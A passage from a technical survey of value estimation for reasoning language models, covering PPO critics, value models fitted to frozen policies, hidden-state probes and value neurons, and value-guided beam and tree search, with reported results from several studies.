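Both standard critics are indistinguishable from guessing. Fixing the policy may have prevented the slide below 50 percent that PPO's critic showed during training, but it didn't produce a critic that tracks value, so the moving target is at most part of the problem. The cumulative critic beats chance by 3 to 4 points. Its confidence interval overlaps slightly with that of the standard cross-entropy critic in both columns, so its advantage over that critic is likely but small.

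These percentages understate what a critic can do because they count every interval equally. A critic that caught every collapse and guessed on the many small shifts would also score only a little above 50. Noise in the sampled changes lowers the scores further, although filtering out the noisiest intervals raised them by at most 1.2 points. For diagnosis, a score on large changes alone would be more informative.

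The amount of data is a more serious limitation. If Chen and colleagues trained their critic on 40 rollouts for each of 1,000 problems, they used about 40,000 rollouts, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their value model for search on 2.5 million completions. A network trained on one outcome per answer needs many similar answers with different outcomes to tell a good step from a bad one. The fixed-policy results are evidence against fitting a critic of the standard design to a small dataset, but they leave open whether one trained on far more data would do better.

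### How the cumulative critic works

The cumulative critic is the TPPO design that adds up one output per token, f(sᵢ), in log-odds. Its prediction at position t is

C(sₜ) = σ(f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ))

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The summing changes how the final reward R reaches the outputs. In a standard critic, the error at position i reaches only the output at position i. Here every later prediction contains f(sᵢ), so for an answer of T tokens the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to f(sᵢ) is

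(1/T) × [(C(sᵢ) − R) + (C(sᵢ₊₁) − R) + … + (C(s_T) − R)]

If an answer fails while the predictions stay high, training pushes down every output in it, and the early ones most, because they are part of more of the summed predictions. The gradients at neighbouring positions differ by only (C(sᵢ) − R)/T, which is 0.00025 for a failed 2,000-token answer with a prediction of 0.5. A single answer therefore does little to distinguish a miscount from the token before it, and the network has to learn the difference from many answers.

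During PPO training, the cumulative critic got the direction of change right more often than PPO's critic, by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checks. After 100 updates there was no difference. The cumulative critic also estimated the level better on competition problems at every position measured, although both critics' errors grew towards the end of an answer.

The choice of loss matters as well as the summing. A cumulative critic with squared error did badly from early in training, and a standard critic with cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the full method. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters. The method requires a right-or-wrong reward, so it doesn't directly suit graded rewards.

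The individual outputs can also be misread. Wang and colleagues found that giving the first output its own weights made training unstable, with the network dividing the log-odds differently between the starting value and the later changes. They therefore use one set of weights for all positions. In that version, the first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If that spread covers different prompts, nearly every prompt starts at a value of about 0.49, however hard it is. The changes over the following tokens then have to account for the prompt's difficulty, and a reader of the curve could mistake this correction for a response to evidence in the text.

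The later outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.002. For the value to fall by 0.992, its log-odds must drop by at least 11, which would take thousands of tokens with outputs of that size. These statistics may come from an early stage of training, when the outputs are still small. If they describe the finished critic, its curve is far too smooth to show a sudden collapse.

### Why a training critic and a retrofit could differ

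A perfect training critic and a perfect retrofit would agree. In practice several features of PPO training could pull them apart.

A training critic always lags slightly behind its policy because the policy keeps changing. Zhou and colleagues found that on failed AIME answers, the squared-error critic's average prediction rose from 0.10 after 30 training steps to 0.60 after 300. Some rise is appropriate for an improving policy, but by the end the critic was overestimating prefixes that mostly led to failure. A value model fitted later to a frozen policy can be trained for as many passes over the data as it needs.

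When a critic trains with λ below 1, the target for each token mixes the final reward with the critic's own predictions for later tokens. The critic's errors near the end of the answer can then spread to the targets for earlier tokens. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6 percent in the target for a token 100 places before the end. The effect was small in the frozen-policy test of Chen and colleagues, where the error on unseen data was 0.169 at λ = 0.95 and 0.161 at λ = 1. Mixing in predictions also can't explain the failures that Kazemnejad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found, because both groups trained with λ = 1. A value model fitted later can use the final reward alone as its target.

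**Clipping slows the critic down.** Kazemnejad and colleagues describe a common form of the PPO critic loss that uses the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for that prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the previous iteration's. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 towards its target, the clipped version has the larger error and no longer changes with the weights, so learning stops for that prefix until the next iteration. If the policy's chance of success from a prefix jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the critic needs at least four iterations to follow. This limit doesn't apply to a value model fitted after training, which has no previous iteration's prediction to stay close to.

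A training critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model or of the policy before reinforcement learning, whereas a value model fitted later can start as a copy of the finished policy. That copy already represents what the policy learned during training, which may make success and failure easier to tell apart. None of these four studies isolates the effect of the starting weights.

**A training critic learns from the rollouts of hundreds of successive policies**, including mistakes the final policy no longer makes. This could help it at prefixes the final policy seldom reaches, where a retrofit has little data. But those rollouts show how earlier policies would have continued, so what the critic learned from them may be wrong for the final policy. A retrofit avoids this problem if other models write only the openings, as in the Value-Guided Search dataset.

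**The critic changes the policy.** Unlike the other reasons, this one would remain even with better fitting. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several methods on the same data. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 37.5 percent with PPO's standard critic, 45.9 percent with the cumulative critic and 38.5 percent with GRPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise changed only the value estimates, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps. There is therefore no single answer to what a critic would have shown during a GRPO run, because different critics would have produced different policies.

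Most of these differences make a later-fitted value model better suited than a training critic to describing a finished policy. Its disadvantage is that researchers rarely give it as much data as a critic is trained on over a whole run.

### The missing comparison

None of the four studies checks a training critic and a later-fitted value model for the same finished policy against the same continuations. Wang and colleagues come closest by scoring PPO's critic and the cumulative critic on answers from a single policy. But both critics had trained alongside a policy, and one of them had trained with a different policy from the one that wrote the answers.

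Some PPO runs already fit a critic briefly to a frozen policy at the start of training. Zhou and colleagues train the critic for 30 steps on rollouts from the frozen initial policy before the first policy update, so that an untrained critic doesn't misdirect that update. Wang and colleagues did the same for 200 steps in one experiment. Using this procedure at the end of a critic-free run would produce the value model that the final policy lacks.

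A direct comparison could run as follows:

1. Train a policy with PPO and keep the final weights of both the policy and its critic.
2. Freeze the policy, sample new rollouts on the training prompts, and fit a second network with the critic's architecture, starting weights and loss, using about as many rollouts as the critic saw. Fit a third network in the same way with a different random seed.
3. On prompts that none of the networks has seen, sample at least 256 continuations at fixed positions in each answer, and after several alternative next steps from the same prefix.
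4. Score all three networks on the level of value, the direction of its changes, the size of large changes, and the ranking of the alternative steps.

The third network shows how much two retrofits differ by chance. The training critic's history could count as the cause of its difference from the retrofits only if that difference is larger. Further retrofits could then isolate the causes one at a time, for instance by starting from the final critic's weights or adding the clipping rule.

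The sampling takes a lot of compute but is feasible. The TPPO design used about 590,000 continuations per policy, and using 256 continuations per position would double that. Researchers could then apply the same retrofitting recipe to a GRPO policy. That policy has no critic for comparison, but they could check whether the retrofitted model's errors against sampled values are about as large as they were for the PPO policy.

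With standard designs, training critics and later-fitted value models may well agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the sampled changes, since both tend to learn the difficulty of the prompt first. Their agreement would then be no evidence that either curve is right, so the experiment also needs the sampled values.

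## Reading success estimates from a frozen model's hidden states

The cheapest way to fit a value model to a frozen policy is to train a probe on the policy's own hidden states. The policy computes these vectors anyway, one per layer for every token it writes, so the probe needs no second language model. The fitting otherwise follows the usual procedure, with the activations as input instead of the text. The simplest probe is a logistic regression,

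f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state at one layer and one token, and training adjusts only w and b. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, train a probe of this kind while the policy is still learning and use its predictions as the baseline.

With unlimited data, the best fit for a probe on a hidden state h is E[R | h], the average reward over all prefixes that produce h. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that this equals the state value only if h retains all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. Most probes read only one or two layers at a few positions, so some of that information may be missing.

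Studies of probes mostly report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are far off.

### Baselines: difficulty, length and text

A probe can rank successes above failures just by recognising hard problems. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline using next-token entropy and prefix length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

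But the model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. A classifier given only the half each problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77, and entropy and prefix length are poor proxies for that information. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, though problems in the same half still differ in difficulty. David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so some of the failures may be unfinished answers.

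Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, separated problem difficulty from information about the particular answer. The policy was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times, and the task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe's input was the first 48 tokens of reasoning, taken only from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin added this restriction because an earlier test had given the probe everything up to the final-answer line. An audit found that 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

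On a first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question, such as proof depth and prompt length, to the baseline. The last column below shows how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same question.

| Input to the predictor | AUROC across questions | Correct answer ranked higher, same question |
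|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| All of these | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the simple features did as well as the hidden states, and combining the two gained 0.053 over the simple features alone (95 percent interval −0.006 to 0.109). Question difficulty can't explain the 74 percent, since both answers in a pair respond to the same question. The 74 percent estimate comes from 73 pairs across 43 questions (interval 64 to 83 percent).

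Kirin also found that the probe may have picked up signs of haste. In 78 percent of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the others. On the 73 pairs, a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75 percent. The probe ranked 53 percent of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems and 57 percent on a sibling of the model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

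Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drew the stronger conclusion that models detect errors their text conceals. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on finished answers from Qwen2.5-3B. On the first reasoning step alone, the probe had 0.79 and a word-frequency classifier had 0.59. To control for difficulty, they sampled five answers to each of 50 problems. On the 18 problems with both correct and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers received an average error score of 0.48 and its correct ones 0.28. The same control found no significant difference for a distilled reasoning model on 14 mixed problems. Because the text classifier was simple, the comparison also does not rule out that a better classifier of the same text would do nearly as well as the probe.

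### Three kinds of failed answer

Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with stronger baselines and used sampled continuations to examine which failures a probe catches. They sampled 144,000 answers from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on the same 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They cut each answer into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong answer, they sampled 8 continuations each from the prompt, the first two steps and every second step after that, except at some points, where they sampled 16.

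From the success rates they computed the best reachable value at step t, the highest success rate at that step or any later one in the same answer:

V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

They treated an answer as beyond recovery once V* fell to 0.1 or below. If the sampled success rates along a wrong answer are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0, V* is 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the answer is beyond recovery from the fourth point on. The dip to 0.1 at the second point doesn't count, because the success rate rises to 0.4 at the third.

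V* separates failures into three kinds. In a capability gap, V* is at or below 0.1 from the start, so the problem is probably beyond the model. In a single-step failure, V* falls to 0.1 or below partway through, and the step where it falls caused the failure. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, and another attempt from the last point could well have succeeded.

Their main probe, which they call the confidence probe, is a small transformer with about 15 to 17 million parameters. Its inputs are hidden states from layers 23 and 24, one position per step, and its training label is the final outcome, copied to every step. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The baseline, a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the answer backtracks and how long its sentences are, had 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead of about 0.035 is statistically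 clear, but it falls short of the 0.05 threshold that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for crediting the hidden states. The probe would have passed against a logistic regression on the same eleven features, which reached only 0.75 and 0.74.

Adding the probe's score to the features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained information that the features lacked. The probe's own AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 once the influence of length, difficulty and three other simple variables was removed.

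The next table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure, meaning it gave the finished answer at least a 50 percent chance of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong answers, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated despite these miss rates. Only about 17 percent of the 8B model's answers were wrong, so a probe that gave every answer an 83 percent chance of being correct would be calibrated and would still miss every failure. A lower cutoff would raise fewer alarms, and a higher one would raise more. The difference between single-step failures and near misses persisted after controls for answer length, problem difficulty, position of the final answer and initial success rate. It was 12.5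 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model.

### A second probe with the opposite ordering

The confidence probe usually gave single-step failures higher final scores than near misses. In a random pair with one of each, the single-step failure scored higher 76 percent of the time with the 8B model and 67 percent with the 4B model. Apart from sampling noise, an exact model of state value would instead score every near miss higher at the last tested point, where a near miss by definition still has a sampled success rate above 0.1 and a single-step failure does not.

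Outcome labels allow this mistake because both kinds of failure are labeled 0. Almost no prefix recurs, so an answer's score depends on which successful answers it resembles. A single-step failure may end in a settled but wrong conclusion that looks much like a right one, though Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They then trained a second probe, the combined probe, on the same hidden states. Its target was 1 for correct answers and the sampled success rate at each tested step for wrong answers. This probe reversed the order, ranking the single-step failure higher only 40 percent of the time with the 8B model and 36 percent with the 4B model. Subhnil and colleagues think the new target caused the reversal, since it trains the probe to score near misses above single-step failures. They can't attribute the reversal to the labels alone, because the combined probe could use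 later steps when scoring earlier ones, weighted the steps differently and was trained on a different schedule.

This problem affects anyone who uses a probe's score to diagnose reasoning errors or reward hacking. Suppose an auditor takes a very low final score to mean that an answer went wrong beyond repair. That reading is right more often than not with the combined probe but usually backwards with the confidence probe, even though both probes use the same activations from the same layers of the same policy. The order of the failures therefore depends on how the auditor trained the probe, and only sampled continuations can settle which order fits the policy.

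Ranking failures is still easier than estimating their value. Subhnil and colleagues trained a third probe, the value probe, only on success rates from recoverable answers. It separated near misses from single-step failures with an AUROC of 0.91, largely because its training target encodes the difference. But its average error in predicting the success rate was 0.126 for the 8B model, worse than the 0.109 from always predicting zero.

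Capability gaps and single-step failures were harder to tell apart, and the confidence probe missed both about equally often. A classifier trained to separate them did better when its inputs came from transcoders, which rewrite part of a layer's computation as a large set of mostly inactive features. For the 8B model, its AUROC was 0.72 with these features, compared with 0.65 with ordinary hidden states and 0.67 for the best baseline without access to the model's internals.

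### Finding the step that ruined the answer

The most useful probe for diagnosis would find the step at which an answer became unrecoverable. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through the answer for the 4B model and 75 percent for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a length rule, which always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the answer's length.

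| Method | Model | Within two steps of the right one | Length rule on the same failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to point to the step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value probe | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointing probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs, even though its input was the whole finished answer. An average of five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting and had no clear lead under the other. The probes therefore extracted a little information beyond length, but too little for any one of them to be useful.

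The confidence probe's curve was no better a guide to which step ruined an answer. For the 8B model, the probe's prediction was 0.035 lower at the ruinous step than at other steps. Against only those steps at a similar position in the answer, the gap shrank to 0.005, and for the 4B model it disappeared. Critics fitted to a frozen policy had much the same weakness, as changes in their predictions barely tracked the changes measured by sampling.

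Two faults in the data may have hidden a better result. Because of an error in extracting the activations, the position meant to represent the final step fell in an earlier step for about half the answers. The step labels are also noisy because they are estimated from 4 to 16 continuations per point. On the 4B model, the assigned kind of failure differed between two rounds of sampling for 84 of the 815 answers that appeared in both. The best score any method could reach against these labels is unknown, and Subhnil and colleagues consider this the more serious limit.

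The alternative to reading hidden states is sampling. A search that samples at every second step and then narrows down the interval came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4 percent of cases, using 6.6 sampled points per answer. That figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same samples that had defined the labels.

### Value neurons and surprise neurons

A probe that uses thousands of activations doesn't show which of them carry the information. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for it in single neurons, meaning single coordinates of the hidden state. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the reward, mostly on Qwen2.5 models that had gone through reinforcement learning, and then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. When the probe made its prediction before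 the model wrote any of its answer, its AUROC stayed roughly level even with 99 percent of the inputs removed. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. The result shows that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, but the removed ones may hold the same information.

Value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. On competition mathematics, question length did better for one model (0.77 against 0.71) and nearly as well for another (0.71 against 0.72). Much of the value neurons' predictive power may therefore come from tracking question difficulty.

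The second kind, dopamine neurons, is named after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. To study them, Xu and colleagues used sampled continuations to measure how much each paragraph changed the chance of success, then trained a probe to predict the change. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3. The results therefore show that it can order large changes, but not that it can find them among hundreds of ordinary paragraphs, as an auditor would need to do. When the probe was used to choose among four candidates for each next paragraph, average accuracy on competition mathematics was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for random choice.

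Xu and colleagues also tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model depends on its value neurons. They set 1 percent of the neurons in one layer to zero and measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Its accuracy was 75.2 percent with no neurons set to zero. Wanda, in the last column, is a standard method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons chosen by Wanda zeroed |
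|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on grade-school mathematics and 16.0 points on science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

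These coordinates clearly affect the model's performance, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so because they carry value. A coordinate that helps predict success can also be used for arithmetic or for keeping track of the problem. Small damage at every token can also add up over a long reasoning answer, while recalling a fact takes only a few tokens. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary. They add that a probe trained on other rollouts might select different neurons, and that some value neurons may just be coordinates with unusually large activations.

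### Information that the policy may not use

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and the policy uses it if changing it would change what the policy does. All the AUROC figures above measure only decodability. A policy could encode a problem's difficulty because that helps it predict text, and a probe could turn this into a success estimate that plays no role in choosing tokens. A large probe can even compute part of the success estimate itself.

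Xu and colleagues offer a reason to expect value inside a policy. For an ideal policy that maximises reward plus some randomness, with temperature τ,

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q(s, a) is the value after choosing token a, adjusted like V for the randomness bonus. The formula links the policy to value, but it also shows why the policy can do without it. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it has no effect on which token is more likely. The policy needs only the differences between its options.

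Several groups have tried to act on the success signal, mostly without gain:

- Yuan and colleagues subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation, which raised accuracy by at most 4 points and at high strength lowered it by 6 in the smaller model. Blending in hidden states from a correct answer at equal weight cut that model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero.
- Kirin chose steering directions in seven ways, and none consistently raised the success rate.
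- Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, trained a probe on hidden states before and after a model asks itself a question about its own solution. Its predictions of success had a Brier score of 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for a 14-billion one. Acting on low scores spoiled correct solutions as often as it rescued wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Their evidence does not establish this, because a failed intervention has several possible explanations. The direction that best predicts errors may not be the one that affects the policy's behavior, and mixing two sets of activations can disrupt the computation whether or not value is part of it. A policy could also use the signal to detect that it is failing but be unable to do better, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

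Failing to decode information from a model's hidden states is equally weak evidence that the information is absent. Subhnil and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a vector to a model's activations made it perform a task in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods had all failed to find the answer in the activations.

A better test of whether the policy uses its estimate of success would measure behaviour instead of accuracy. A researcher could shift the activations just enough to move the probe's estimate from 0.9 to 0.1, confirm that the policy still handles routine steps, and count how often it rechecks its work or starts again. If it did so more often than after a random shift of the same size, that would be evidence that the policy acts on its own estimate.

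## Search guided by a fitted value model

Using a success estimate to choose among several continuations written by the policy works better than pushing the policy's activations along the estimate's direction, which has brought little gain. The policy's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the choices. Search algorithms differ mainly in how much text they choose at a time and how far they look ahead.

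### Reweighting the next token

The finest-grained method adjusts the policy's probability for each possible next token a:

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(β · g(s followed by a))

Here g is a score from the value model, β sets the strength of the guidance, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method usually scores only the policy's most likely tokens, for example the top ten.

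Suppose g is the logarithm of the exact state value and β is 1, so the exponential equals the value. If two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 lead to values of 0.2 and 0.6, the products are 0.12 and 0.24, which normalize to new probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. By Bayes' rule, these are the two tokens' shares of the policy's successful answers. With exact values at every token, the method would produce only correct answers, each as often as it occurs among the policy's correct answers.

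The value model has to score every candidate at every token, which is slow, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in its fitted values can compound when it intervenes that often.

### Beam search over blocks

Block-wise beam search needs a score only at the end of each block, which can be a sentence or several thousand tokens. With a budget of N generations and a beam width of w, it works as follows:

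1. Sample N blocks from the prompt.
2. Score every partial answer with the value model and keep the N/w with the highest scores.
3. Sample w new blocks from each of these and go back to step 2, until every answer ends.
4. Pick the finished answer with the highest value (best-of-N), or take a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its value (a weighted majority vote).

In this example, N = 4 and w = 2, and the question is again how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 but not by 2. The numbers are invented. Two partial answers have survived the first round. One contains a plan to subtract the multiples of 6 from the multiples of 3, and the other contains a plan to list the odd multiples of 3. The policy writes two new blocks for each.

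| Plan so far | New block | State value | Value model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | "There are 29 multiples of 3." | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Subtract | "There are 30 multiples of 3." | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| List | "They are 15, 21, 27 and so on up to 99." | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| List | "They are 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 99." | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The search keeps the blocks with estimates of 0.60 and 0.55. Their average state value is 0.925, compared with 0.55 for all four blocks. Some estimates are off by 0.35, but the search would have kept the same blocks using exact values, because the estimates and the exact values rank the blocks in the same order.

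If the estimate for the miscount rises from 0.30 to 0.58, the search keeps the miscount and drops the correct list. The average state value then falls to 0.50, which is worse than choosing at random. A search that compares more candidates has more chances to pick one whose value is overestimated.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search looks several steps ahead before it commits to one. It builds a tree whose nodes are prefixes and whose branches are possible next tokens or sentences. Each simulation has four stages:

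1. **Select.** From the current prefix, follow the branch with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)), and repeat until the path reaches a prefix that has no score yet. Q is the average value found so far beneath a branch, N counts visits, and c is a constant.
2. **Expand.** Add the policy's most likely continuations of that prefix as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the prefix with the value model. The classic version of the algorithm instead plays each branch out to the end.
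4. **Back up.** Average the score into Q for every branch on the path, and add one to each visit count.

After a fixed number of simulations, the search usually commits to the branch with the most visits and starts again from there.

Suppose c is 1 and the current prefix has had nine visits. Token A has a policy probability of 0.6, six visits and a Q of 0.40. Token B has a probability of 0.2, two visits and a Q of 0.60. Their selection scores are 0.40 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.66 and 0.60 + 0.2 × 3/3 = 0.80, so the next simulation follows B, although the policy would sample A three times as often.

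### From kept critics to fitted value models

In 2021, Leblond and colleagues guided searches with their translation value network, which they had fitted after the policy. For English to French, tree search scored 86.3 and ordinary beam search 84.5 on a metric that compares the translation with the source sentence. Tree search did no better on BLEU (39.1 against 39.2), which their network predicted poorly.

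*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the training critic, which developers usually discard. Its method, PPO-MCTS, used the critic to evaluate nodes in a tree search that branches on the next token. The share of successful outputs rose from 52 to 87 percent when the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, and from 65 to 91 percent in the reverse task. Using the same critic to pick the best of 50 finished texts gave almost no gain, at 51 and 66 percent. One possible reason is that the tree search scored completed texts with the actual reward, not the critic.

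Two tests on chatbot replies show that the search depended on both the critic and the tree. Plain sampling from the policy earned an average reward of 1.72, and PPO-MCTS earned 1.75. Replacing the critic with the reward model lowered the reward to 1.70, probably because a reward model learns to judge finished text. Choosing each token by the critic's score alone, without a tree, lowered it to 0.89. By a naive count, tree search with 50 simulations per token is about 100 times slower than sampling, although reusing parts of the tree recovers some of that time.

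Also in 2023, Yu and colleagues fitted a value model to a fixed policy and used it in a sentence-by-sentence beam search. The table compares methods that each sampled 20 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers.

| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.3% | 10.3% |
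| Pick the best finished solution, outcome labels | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Pick the best finished solution, step labels | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Beam search with the value model | 69.0% | 78.7% |

With 100 samples, the search led the best alternative by only 2 to 3 points. Yu and colleagues reported results for the best beam size in each setting, which favours the search slightly. They argue for judging steps by state value rather than correctness, and the Game of 24 supports this because a correct step can still leave numbers that can't make 24. In that game, labels for whether a step was correct matched labels for whether it was both correct and helpful only 56.9 percent of the time, against 98.6 percent in grade-school mathematics. A model trained on correctness alone failed to guide the search in the Game of 24 but did as well as the value model in grade-school mathematics.

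In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted value models to fixed policies and used them to guide tree search. On grade-school mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 41.4 to about 52 percent but used five times as many tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens, followed by a weighted vote, did just as well. On tasks where early choices matter more, the search outperformed sampling with a similar number of tokens, scoring 71.3 against 50.6 percent in the Game of 24 and 98.8 against 73.8 percent in chess endgames.

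Their tests, like the PPO-MCTS tests, showed that choosing each token by value alone can make results worse. On a dialogue task, always taking the token with the highest value lowered the average reward from 0.32 to −1.30, while a tree search with the same value model raised it to 2.22. Tree search also uses the policy's own probabilities and averages many estimates, which may limit the damage from any single error.

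Neither approach suits current reasoning models well. These models are trained without a critic, so there is none to keep, and running dozens of simulations per token takes too much compute for answers of 10,000 tokens. Newer methods sample long blocks or whole steps and use a fitted value model to choose among them.

### Value-Guided Search

Wang and colleagues tested block-wise beam search on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the answers, and the value model fitted to its completions guided the search. The search used a beam width of 2 and blocks of 4,096 tokens. Several independent searches ran in parallel so that the finished answers would not all share the same opening, and a weighted majority vote chose the final answer.

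| Method, 256 generations per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Block search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the budget for the 45.7 percent result as 64 generations, but the detailed results list it under 256. More than half of the 6-point gain comes from weighting the votes, which uses the value model only to judge finished answers. Choosing blocks during the search adds 2.5 points, with half as many finished answers to vote on because the search discards one of every two blocks.

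To isolate the effect of choosing blocks with the value model, Wang and colleagues ran the same search with random choices, keeping the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy was lower than with guided choices across the budgets they tried. When half of the parallel searches chose at random and half used the value model, accuracy was roughly in between.

Of the block sizes tried on AIME 2024, from 16 to 16,384 tokens, 4,096 did best at all three budgets tested, and smaller blocks did worse. Answers could not exceed 16,384 tokens, so blocks of 4,096 allow at most four choices per answer. Guided answers averaged 11,219 tokens, or about three blocks. Two short blocks from the same prefix probably differ little in value, so the choice between them depends on the value model's errors. After 4,096 tokens, one attempt may have found the solution while the other is stuck.

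Tuning the block size on AIME 2024, which also counts towards the average, could have inflated the result. But the search gained only 1 point on that competition (72.0 against 71.0 percent), and nearly all of the improvement came from the other three.

The same value model also guided larger DeepSeek models. With 7 billion parameters and 128 generations, search scored 56.4 percent and majority voting 50.5 percent. With 14 billion parameters and 64 generations, search led by less, with 61.0 percent to voting's 59.6, and on AIME 2025 it did worse than voting, with 59.6 percent to 67.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning no longer resembles the text on which they trained the value model. But the number of generations also halved with each step up in model size, so the search had fewer to choose from.

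### Search for agents and search during training

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, applies the method to an agent that answers questions by searching document collections. Databricks trained the agent using a group of rollouts per prompt instead of a critic, then fitted a 4-billion-parameter value model to the finished agent's own rollouts. At every step, the agent writes two candidate queries, summaries or answers, and the search keeps the one the value model scores higher.

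The gain depended on the task. A simpler method, in which the agent produces several answers in parallel and then combines them itself, helped on all six benchmarks. Unlike selection, combining can produce an answer better than any of its inputs, and on one benchmark it did so 23.7 percent of the time with five inputs.

*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moved the search into GRPO training. Half of the six answers in each group came from ordinary sampling and half from a search. The search sampled four candidate paragraphs, ran eight simulations on them, and repeatedly dropped the lower-scoring half. It reused the frozen value model from Value-Guided Search, although the policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

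| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, sampled answers | 0.172 | 0.297 |
| Average reward, searched answers | 0.235 | 0.351 |
| Prompts where search did better | 22% | 25% |
| Prompts where search did worse | 10% | 14% |
| Rank correlation of candidate scores | 0.239 | 0.146 |

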